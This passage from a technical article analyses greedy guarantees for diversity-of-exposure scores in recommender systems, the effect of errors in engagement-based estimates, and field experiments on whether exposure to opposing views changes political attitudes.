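That method has to store every article. Wang and colleagues also give one that uses limited memory. It prepares a separate feed for each predicted visit, updates the unused feeds as articles arrive, and shows the reader the best unused feed when she visits. If it prepares for *T*′ visits and she makes *T*, it guarantees 1/(4(*T*′ − *T* + 1)) of the optimum. That is 25% if the forecast is exact, but only about 4% if the forecast is 30 visits and she makes 25. A second version uses several forecasts at once and guarantees up to 12.5% without needing an accurate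 forecast.

All of this assumes that click probabilities stay the same. If reading an article changes what a user believes or shares, the platform's current choices change the allocation problem it faces later. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue that a correction made at a single moment may not last, because the same feedback continues afterwards. They suggest optimising over a longer period.

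Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, use a model in which each opinion is a weighted average. With one issue, and no friends who influence the user, it becomes:

tomorrow's leaning = λ × (original leaning) + (1 − λ) × ((1 − *b*) × today's leaning + *b* × the article's leaning)

Here λ is the user's stubbornness and *b* is the article's influence. Suppose Ana starts at −0.5, λ is 0.2, *b* is 0.25, and she sees an article at +1. Her leaning moves to −0.2. If she sees such an article every day, her leaning eventually settles at +0.25. Because the articles have persuaded her, her daily range falls from 1.5 to 0.75, which lowers the range score.

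The change can also create increasing returns. Suppose Ana has 100 followers at +0.5, and she shares with the earlier probability of 0.25 × (1 − *d*/2), where *d* is the larger distance in leaning. The platform adds up daily range scores, and only Ana's leaning changes. On Tuesday, it can show her a new article at +1:

| Monday's feed | Ana's leaning on Tuesday | Her chance of sharing with each follower | Gain from Tuesday's article |
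|---|---|---|---|
| No article | −0.5 | 0.0625 | 1.5 + 3.1 = 4.6 |
| An article at +1 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 + 5.0 = 6.2 |

Monday's article makes Tuesday's more valuable, so the total over both days is not submodular. The greedy rule still guarantees at least half of the best possible score for each day, given users' leanings that morning. But it ignores how today's placements affect later days, so the guarantee does not extend to the week.

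Authors and other creators also respond. In the model of Schüepp and colleagues, they move towards the opinions of the people who consume their work. A recommender that always shows users the closest match then divides creators into clusters. The paper's alternative recommender also takes account of people up to *d* steps from the user in the network. A larger *d* gives fewer clusters, but users like the recommended content less.

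How much this matters depends on how quickly people change. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated a large population whose opinions and feeds influence each other, and found that many kinds of content did little to change opinions. If real users respond the same way, a platform that regularly updates its estimates of their leanings could treat those leanings as fixed between updates. But this result comes from a simulation, where the speed of change depends on the numbers the modellers choose.

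### What survives when a score is nearly submodular

No useful guarantee is possible for monotone scores in general. *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (Feldman and Izsak, 2014) gives an example in which a platform may choose up to half of the available items. Every permitted set scores 0 except one secret set of the maximum size, which scores 1, as do all larger sets. This score is monotone, but the platform can find the secret set only by trying sets one by one, and with 100 items there are about 10²⁹ to try.

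Scores that are close to submodular are easier. With only a cap on the total, the greedy rule guarantees 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the optimum, where γ is the submodularity ratio. Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017), in *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints*, extended this approach to matroids. At each step, their algorithm finds the additions that would complete the allocation and have the largest total of separate gains, then makes one of them at random. It guarantees

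1 / (1 + 1/γ)²

of the optimum on average. If γ is 1, this is only 25%, half of what the ordinary rule guarantees for submodular scores. In tests on tasks such as summarising videos, the ordinary rule did about as well as the random one and often better, so the low figure may reflect the proof more than the usual result.

Another measure asks how much one item can raise another's gain. Wang, Moran and colleagues, in *Approximation for Maximizing Monotone Non-decreasing Set Functions with a Greedy Method*, call the largest such factor α the *elemental curvature*. If α is above 1 and a full allocation has *K* pairs, the ordinary greedy rule guarantees 1/(1 + μ) under a matroid, where

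μ = α^*K* × (α^*K* − 1) / (*K* × (α − 1))

| Largest increase in a pair's gain from adding one other pair | Guarantee with 10 placements | Guarantee with 50 placements |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 32% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.04% |

Small effects can build up over many placements, so even a 10% increase makes the guarantee useless for a large allocation. With co-exposure, a gain can rise from 0 to a positive number, so α has no upper limit and there is no guarantee.

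Feldman and Izsak instead count how many other pairs can raise a pair's gain, regardless of how much they raise it. If this number is at most *d*, their version of the greedy rule guarantees 1/(*d* + 2) under a matroid. Suppose nobody shares articles and the platform has one article from each side. Only the opposing article can make Ana's article more valuable, so *d* is 1 and the guarantee for co-exposure is one third, even though γ is 0. With ten articles from each side, the guarantee falls to one twelfth. If people do share, *d* can reach the thousands, because it includes opposing articles given to anyone who might reach the same people. The running time also grows exponentially with *d*.

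A platform can avoid a ratio of 0 by giving some credit for seeing one side. Suppose seeing both sides is worth 1 and seeing only one is worth *a*, where *a* is at most one half. The sides' separate gains sum to 2*a* and their joint gain is 1, so the ratio γ is 2*a*. The same ratio holds for the whole network if articles spread independently.

But the platform can do better than the guarantee for that ratio by running the ordinary greedy rule on a stand-in score that gives one half for each side a user sees. This stand-in is submodular and always lies between the real score and 1/(2*a*) times the real score. The greedy rule reaches at least half of the best stand-in score, so the real score is at least 2*a* × ½ = *a* times its maximum.

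| Credit for seeing one side | Submodularity ratio | Guarantee of the random algorithm | Guarantee from the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | None | None |

The stand-in can be useful even when one side earns no credit, because the platform can check the result afterwards. This is part of a method that Lu and colleagues call *sandwich approximation*. It runs the greedy rule on the real score and on submodular scores that lie above or below it, then keeps whichever result has the highest real score. If *S* is the greedy choice for the upper score, then under a matroid:

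guaranteed share of the real optimum = ½ × (real score of *S*) / (upper score of *S*)

Suppose *S* shows each side to 600 people, and 400 of them see both. The real score is 400 and the stand-in score is 600, so the platform knows *S* achieves at least a third of the best possible co-exposure. If the two sides reach separate communities, the real score is 0 and the check guarantees nothing.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on their two-product model, using four networks from film, book and music sites. With interaction strengths estimated from users' records, the real score was at least 99.6% of the upper score when they chose starters to spread one product and kept the other's fixed. It was 82.5% to 97.3% when they chose starters for one product to help the other. With stronger, invented interactions, the lowest ratio was 49.2%, which still guarantees about 31% of the optimum under a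 simple cap on the number of starters.

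## What if the values are estimated from clicks and shares?

The greedy guarantee applies to whatever score the platform gives the algorithm. In practice the platform estimates that score, and much of the data it uses records engagement, such as clicks, shares, replies and time spent.

Engagement is better evidence for some parts of the score than for others. If Ana's followers have often shared similar articles, that is direct evidence of how far the next one will spread. Many platforms also score how much a post benefits its reader, but a click is only indirect evidence of that, since people click on things they later regret. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms use engagement anyway because they need something they can measure, and the goal of keeping users entertained is too broad to determine which post to show to whom.

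### When small errors cost little

Let *f* be the true score and *g* the estimate. Suppose *g* is also monotone, submodular and non-negative, and differs from *f* by at most δ × *f*(*O*) for every permitted allocation, where *O* is the allocation with the highest true score. As with TDEM's sampling error, *g* may be too low for *O* and too high for the greedy choice, so the greedy rule guarantees only ½ − 1.5δ of the true optimum. If no estimate is off by more than 4% of the optimum, the guarantee is still 44%.

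If a platform estimates leanings and sharing probabilities and puts them into the exposure model, the resulting *g* is submodular because it is still an exposure score. But δ can be large even if the estimates are nearly right. Suppose every user has ten followers of their own and passes an article to each with probability 0.1. Over 20 steps of sharing, the article reaches 21 people on average. A platform that estimates the probability as 0.11 would expect it to reach 64.

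### When the estimate is not submodular

A platform might instead train a model to predict engagement with a whole feed. Its predictions may not have diminishing returns. If each prediction can be off by up to a fraction δ of the optimum, then the comparison of two allocations at each step of the greedy proof can be wrong by up to 2δ. These errors add up over *k* placements, and the guarantee falls to ½ − *k*δ. With 50 placements, errors of 1% reduce it to zero.

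*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) measures each error as a share of the allocation's own value, which is stricter for small allocations. If no error exceeds a share ε, the paper's proof implies that the greedy rule reaches at least 1/(2 + 2*k*ε/(1 − ε)) of the optimum under a matroid constraint, where *k* is the number of placements. With errors of up to 1%, the guarantee is 33% of the optimum for 50 placements but only 4.5% for 1,000.

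An example adapted from Hassidim and Singer (2016), *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, shows how the rule goes wrong. Suppose many of the possible placements reach the same 99 people, and each of the others reaches one person whom no other placement reaches. The rule starts with a placement that reaches the 99. Adding a new person would bring the true total to 100, but the estimated total would be 99. Adding a duplicate placement gives an estimate of 99.01, however many duplicates there already are, so the rule keeps adding duplicates. With 1,000 placements it reaches 99 people, when it could have reached 1,098.

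A better algorithm does not solve this in general. Hassidim and Singer prove that if the errors can follow the worst possible pattern, no algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the optimum with a reasonable number of evaluations, even if every error stays within a fixed percentage, however small. Horel and Singer show that the same holds even if the errors shrink as the number of items *n* grows, as long as they stay somewhat above 1/√*n*. For a million user–article pairs, 1/√*n* is 0.1%.

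In their proof, Horel and Singer hide a group of valuable items among ordinary ones. Almost every large set contains close to its proportional share of the valuable items, so an estimate that reports the average is accurate for nearly every set an algorithm might try, but it doesn't show which items are valuable. They design the score so that small sets don't show this either.

### Random errors and consistent errors

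Errors in practice may be less harmful than that. Hassidim and Singer also study errors drawn independently at random for each allocation. Evaluating the same allocation again gives the same error, so repeating the evaluation does not reduce it.

The ordinary greedy rule can still fail badly. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible placements are worth 32 each, the rest are worth 1, and each estimated total has a typical random error of 10%. Once the total reaches a few hundred, a valuable placement adds less to the estimate than a large overestimate does. There are 999 times as many ordinary placements that could be overestimated, so the rule mostly picks those.

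The remedy is to average the estimates of many similar allocations, for example by adding different small sets of extra placements to each candidate. Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*, use this to get close to 63% of the optimum under a matroid, the same ratio as without errors, if the number of placements is large enough. They also simulated a non-monotone problem with 50 items and no constraint. A standard algorithm reached 94% of the optimum with exact values and 60% with noisy ones, and averaging raised the noisy result to 74%. A random choice reached 55%.

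This method needs errors that are independent and average out to zero, which is unlikely when values are estimated from clicks. If people click on provocative posts more than they value them, the platform overvalues every allocation that contains such posts, and averaging similar allocations does not remove the error.

Suppose Ana has four slots, and the platform has four calm posts worth 3 each to her and four provocative posts worth 1 each. The value of a feed is the sum of its posts' values. From clicks, the platform estimates the calm posts at 3 each and the provocative posts at 4 each. The greedy rule therefore shows her the four provocative posts, which have the highest possible estimated value, 16. Their true value is 4, the lowest of any full feed, while the four calm posts are worth 12. Calculating an upper bound on the optimum would not reveal the error, because the calculation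 uses the same estimates.

As with the stand-in score for co-exposure, a weak guarantee remains if the overvaluation has a limit. If a submodular estimate always lies between the true score and *b* times that score, the rule is guaranteed at least 1/(2*b*) of the best possible true score. Here *b* is 4, so the guarantee is 12.5%, and the rule got 33%. But if provocative posts leave Ana worse off, their true value is negative, and no *b* is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

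### Values biased against some groups

A platform may know that its estimates favour some groups of content without knowing by how much. In *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023) mention that fans who disliked the all-female cast of the 2016 *Ghostbusters* remake lowered its online rating.

When the score is the sum of the items' values, capping each group at its proportional share largely corrects for bias in the estimates. The bias changes how groups compare with each other but not the order of items within each group, so the platform still picks the best items from each.

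With diminishing returns, bias can also change the order within a group. Suppose a list has one slot for a small outlet, and an article's score is its relevance if it is about health, but the square root of its relevance if it is about tax. The outlet's health article has a true relevance of 20 and its tax article 100, so they should score 20 and 10. If the platform underestimates the outlet's relevance by a factor of 100, they score 0.2 and 1, and the platform wrongly picks the tax article. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no choice of caps on the groups can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum for all such scores.

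Their algorithm uses one group, assumed to be free of bias, to work out how many slots each topic should get. It then fills each topic's slots with a proportional number of items from every group, picking those with the highest estimates. The estimated order is correct within one topic and one group.

For long enough lists, this gets as close to the true optimum as desired, but only if each item belongs to one topic and the groups do not differ systematically in true value. With three topics, two equal groups and a target of 90%, the theorem requires lists of tens of billions of items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

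The algorithm did well on much shorter lists. In simulations with 50 songs, it kept more than 95% of the value achievable without bias, even when the platform saw less than 1% of one group's true values. Ignoring the bias lost up to 12%. On film data, the algorithm beat both ignoring the bias and using simple proportional caps by at least 3% for 14 of 31 sets of genres.

The method could suit a platform whose estimates favour one political side, if the platform believes that both sides produce equally good articles. It is less suitable for provocative posts, because a proportional share is too much if those posts really are worth less to readers.

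### Learning from past feeds

So far, we have assumed that the platform can estimate the value of any allocation, but often it has only records of past feeds and how well each one did. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, prove that such records may not be enough, even for coverage scores. These scores can be predicted accurately after learning from examples, and the greedy rule can maximise them if it can evaluate any set. But no algorithm can guarantee a fixed share of the optimum from a reasonable number of past examples, whatever distribution they come from.

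In rough outline, the construction has one publisher whose articles keep covering new topics, while every other publisher's articles start to repeat one another after the first few. It also includes news round-ups that together cover every topic. Small past feeds contain so few articles from each publisher that all publishers look equally good, and large ones contain enough round-ups to cover every topic. The best feed contains only articles from the publisher that doesn't repeat itself, but no one can tell from the records which publisher that is.

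A model trained on these records would predict the value of similar feeds well. Researchers usually test such models on similar feeds, but the best feed is unlike any in the records.

Platforms can get around this by trying new allocations on some users, which provides the missing information but risks showing those users poor feeds. They can also use records that contain more than totals. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) avoids the impossibility result by assuming that each record also reveals something about what the items cover. A social network's records are usually richer than those in the theorem because the network knows which users an article reached.

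Low curvature also helps. Balkanski and colleagues use past examples to get close to (1 − *c*)² of the optimum, where *c* is the curvature. This fraction is 56% if *c* is 0.25, but zero if *c* is 1, as it generally is for the range score on a real network.

### Do people value what they engage with?

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets in the feed ranked by predicted engagement and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

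The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
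| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranking therefore served users slightly better overall but worse on politics, where a platform would most want to use an exposure score. The differences are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's user base.

The type of engagement also matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the ranking favoured.

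Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, possibly because people often reply to disagree. This explanation is tentative, since the data on individual engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people. According to code Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

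*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models users who make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want on reflection. The platform wants to make them better off but sees only their engagement. Changes that increase engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes. The invented numbers below illustrate this for Ana, where the net value of a post is what she gets from it minus the value of her time:

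| Ana's feed | Posts read per visit | Net value per post | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Better posts | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Posts that are harder to stop reading | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Posts that are harder still to stop reading | 30 | −0.01 | −0.3 |

If the platform counts posts read, each changed feed looks better than the original, and the last looks best. But that last feed leaves Ana worse off than if she had stayed away, so on reflection she deletes the app. In the model, too, engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

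### The platforms' case for engagement

Platforms reply that people come back to feeds ranked by engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises public evidence and a workshop with 18 experts, most of them from large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

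These figures compare a chronological feed with each platform's full ranking, which also includes measures of quality. In Lawfare, people with long experience of the industry argue that companies don't optimise engagement alone, because they need their platforms to stay healthy in the long run. Some experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe support this. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for one group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time fell at first but was higher after three months.

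Retention is therefore a better proxy for value than clicks, although people may also return out of habit. But it is much harder to use in a greedy rule, because the rule needs a value for each placement immediately, and a user's decision to leave may come months later and depend on hundreds of posts.

Platforms can ask users directly instead, but few people answer surveys, so platforms have to predict everybody else's answers. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. The resulting score may have less bias than clicks but more random error.

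### Other signals and the variety of views

Replacing engagement with users' stated preferences can make feeds less varied. Milli and colleagues reranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the participant wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the participant's own side but about as much towards the other side.

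A more accurate estimate of what users want could therefore lower the range score. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without increasing the share of tweets from the participant's own side. With only 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few polite ones from opponents.

Another approach is to look for posts that appeal to both sides. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study in which comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a small non-profit platform, Sparkable, that promotes posts rated highly by people who had previously disagreed.

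*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political positions. Across all five, daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The loss of engagement was small, at least on desktop computers, the only devices where the researchers could change the feeds.

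Posts can appeal to both sides without giving users much exposure diversity. For a user at −0.5, a feed of posts at 0 that everyone likes has a range of only 0.5. Adding news from opposing outlets could raise the range much more, but some of those articles might appeal to only one side.

### Errors in leanings

The range score depends on leanings rather than on how much users value an article, but platforms have to infer leanings too. If every leaning is wrong by at most 0.1, a user's estimated range can be wrong by up to 0.2. That error matters little for a true range of 1.5, but a lot in a network of like-minded people where most ranges are below 0.3.

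Even random errors tend to make the estimated range too large, because the range depends on the two most extreme leanings. Suppose a user at 0 sees ten articles, all truly at 0, and the platform's estimates of all 11 leanings have independent errors spread evenly between −0.2 and +0.2. The estimated range is then 0.33 on average, although the true range is 0. A rule that selects the largest estimated gains will also tend to pick articles whose leanings the platform has exaggerated.

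Milli and colleagues had both the participants and the language model GPT-4 label tweets. Participants' politics can distort their judgement, while GPT-4 has its own biases and was given only the text, without images or linked pages. Both sets of labels led to similar conclusions about the ranking as a whole. This agreement is reassuring for averages, but allocating articles requires knowing the leaning of each one.

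Users' leanings are still harder to estimate, because past recommendations affect the evidence. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. If Ana has seen only left-wing articles, the platform cannot tell from her clicks how she would react to others, and it may place her further left than she is. It would then overestimate how much a right-wing article widens her range and underestimate her chance of sharing it.

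### Creators who adapt to the score

Estimates based on past articles can become less accurate once creators learn what the platform rewards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages aimed at groups such as African Americans and Christians. They mostly copied content that had already drawn high engagement.

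Milli and colleagues note that such incentives could make the long-term effects of engagement ranking larger than their audit suggests. If users have learned to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed contains those tweets too, so comparing the two feeds misses part of the effect. Stray and colleagues expect that creators' incentives would strengthen the effects of their alternative rankings if a whole platform adopted those rankings.

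A diversity score also creates incentives. For a user at −0.5, an article at +0.2 gives a range of 0.7, while one at +1 gives 1.5. A publisher could more than double its article's direct gain by adding a headline that makes the platform classify it as extreme, without changing the argument. The squared-gap score removes this incentive, since an article at +1 gains nothing. For this user, it rewards articles at +0.25 most, so publishers would instead try to make their articles look moderate.

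The greedy proof treats the articles and their scores as fixed, so it does not cover these responses. A platform that found a small δ when it introduced its score would have to keep checking δ on new articles. Surveys of randomly chosen users and posts help here, because creators cannot choose who answers.

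## Does seeing opposing views do what the score assumes?

Even a platform that knew every leaning exactly would be assuming that people are better off seeing a wider range of views. The range score rises by the same amount whether a right-wing article informs a left-wing reader, bores her or makes her furious. The case for such a score usually combines three claims: that feeds narrow what people see, that wider exposure changes what they know or think, and that this change is good. Researchers have tested the first two claims in large field experiments, nearly all with American users, but the third is partly a question of values.

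### Do feeds narrow what people see?

Most people's feeds lean towards their own side, but few people are cut off from the other. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all adult Americans active on Facebook in summer 2020. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics, and each page or group got the average score of its audience. The median user received 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter from them. Politics made up only 6.9% of the median feed.

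These figures don't show whether users or the ranking are responsible. Users choose whom to follow, and the ranking then selects from what those accounts post. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, separated the two effects by offering Facebook users subscriptions to randomly chosen liberal or conservative outlets. That experiment produced the finding, described earlier, that Facebook supplied fewer posts from opposing outlets, even to their subscribers.

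Ranking does not always narrow a feed, though. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred people would see in X's ranked feed and in its chronological one. The conservative share of political content rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked feed for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents together. The algorithm favoured conservative posts in general, which gave Democrats more variety, but among posts by political activists it favoured each user's own side.

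People's own connections seem to strongly affect which views they see. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) ran automated Twitter accounts that behaved neutrally but began by following different news sources. The study found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed, but what an account saw depended heavily on its first connections. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes experiments in which automated accounts with a visible political side followed real users. It attributes political sorting on the platform to users blocking accounts from the other side.

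Researchers can disagree about the ranking's role even when they use the same data. González-Bailón and colleagues analysed news links on Facebook during the 2020 election and concluded that the feed algorithm increased ideological segregation. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), replied that the evidence showed no overall increase, at least for that sample and period. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased both the division between audiences and the consumption of extreme content. Rankings can therefore narrow what people see, but how much they do so in practice depends on the platform. A platform that attributes all of this narrowing to its algorithm will overestimate how much a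 new one could reduce it.

### Opposing politicians and opposing newspapers

People who see more of the other side's views may not move towards them. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They then offered a random group $11 each to follow an automated account for a month. Every day the account retweeted 24 messages from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Participants did not know in advance what it would post.

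On a seven-point scale of policy views, Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which is no clear change. On average, neither group moved towards the views it had seen.

Bail and colleagues also give a figure of 0.60 points for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. The method attributes the whole group's shift to the 53 people who complied fully, so this figure is bound to be larger than the one for the whole group and is not separate evidence that close reading hardens opinions. The researchers also note that political elites are more polarised than ordinary voters, that people might have ignored the messages without payment, and that the Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind.

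Levy used news outlets instead, and didn't pay anyone to subscribe. In early 2018, Levy offered participants up to four outlets from one side, such as the *New York Times* or Fox News, and about half accepted at least one. Of the 37,494 people who began, 17,635 answered a second survey about two months later. It included a *feeling thermometer*, a rating of each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between a person's two ratings is a common measure of *affective polarisation*, or hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

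The gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered outlets from their own side. For those who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.96 degrees. The outlets had no measurable effect on political opinions.

These two experiments are compatible because Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while Levy's only clear effect was on feelings. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that the sources also differed. A senator's attack on the other party and a newspaper report can have the same leaning, so the exposure model would give them the same value.

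*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. In its simulations, diverse exposure reduces polarisation if people move towards the views they encounter, but can increase it if they mostly move away. The paper acknowledges that the field experiments don't establish this mechanism. Its model also treats both sides alike, so it cannot explain why only Republicans moved.

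### The 2020 election studies

The largest test of exposure itself was a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta, which could not block publication of the results. For three months around the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of some of the 23,377 users in the sample. The share of like-minded content was 36.2% in the treated group and 53.7% in the control group.

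The other side's share was 27.9% instead of 20.7%, which accounts for less than half of the difference. The rest went to sources in the middle. Treated users also saw slightly less content that was uncivil. The treatment had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not effects as small as Levy's, which was 0.03. However, their sample was large enough that they would probably have detected an effect of that size on affective polarisation.

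This is strong evidence that a moderate change in the mix of sources would not have much effect, but it is a weaker test of the range score. The average person in the control group already saw about 55 posts a day from sources on the other side, and the average treated person saw about 71. A range depends only on the two most extreme leanings, so it would hardly have changed for most people. If 7% of those posts were political, as in the median feed, the treatment added only about one political post a day from the other side. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when somebody who sees no opposing views on an issue then sees one.

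Two related studies changed the feed in other ways and found no detectable effects on political opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but saw uncivil content less often on Facebook. The other study removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The result for reshared posts matters here because the exposure model relies on sharing for much of its reach.

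Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, question the comparison made in the chronological-feed study. Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group's feed changed during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. This could explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference that Guess and colleagues found between the two feeds.

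The experiment on like-minded sources ran on the same dates. The emergency changes probably affected both of its groups, so the comparison between them should still be fair, but the results come from an unusually restrained version of Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues also caution that they could not measure the effects of years of earlier use, and that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good.

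### Switching an algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the effect of switching between feeds depends on the direction of the switch. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had to switch, and others kept the feed they already used.

People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on policies and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political views, and neither change affected affective polarisation.

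The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they would continue to see after switching it off. The Facebook study of chronological feeds could have missed such an effect because its participants had used the ranked feed for years. But X users had chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the chronological one may simply have been easier to influence. The exposure model cannot represent this effect because it assumes that placing an article never changes whom people follow.

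The ranked feed differed from the chronological one in its sources as well as its political leaning. News outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. We therefore cannot tell how much of the shift in opinion came from the additional conservative content and how much from seeing fewer posts by news outlets and more by activists.

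The results also fit poorly with the idea that people change their minds because they see a wider range of views. Democrats saw a larger increase in opposing content, yet their views hardly changed. The shift was mostly among Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to conservative messages. The sample was too small to test this difference between the groups reliably.

### Changing the tone instead of the leaning

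In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw on X. A browser extension intercepted the feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts expressing at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of the average feed.

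After three days without changes, the extension reranked some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved these posts down, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added more of them, choosing posts that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals are wide. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were rarer, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. The study covered only people who saw at least some politics on X, and it measured attitudes only a day after the experiment ended.

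The range score would misjudge both removing a hostile article and adding one. Suppose Ana, at −0.5, sees a calm article at +0.5 and a hostile one at +1. Hiding the hostile article reduces her range from 1.5 to 1, so the score falls, although the experiment suggests she may feel warmer towards the other side. Adding a hostile article at −0.5, which matches her own view, leaves the score unchanged, although it may make her feel colder towards the other side.

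### Five rankings over six months

The longest of these experiments, by Stray and colleagues, tested five alternative rankings over six months. Together the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the feeling thermometer fell by about 1.5 degrees because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

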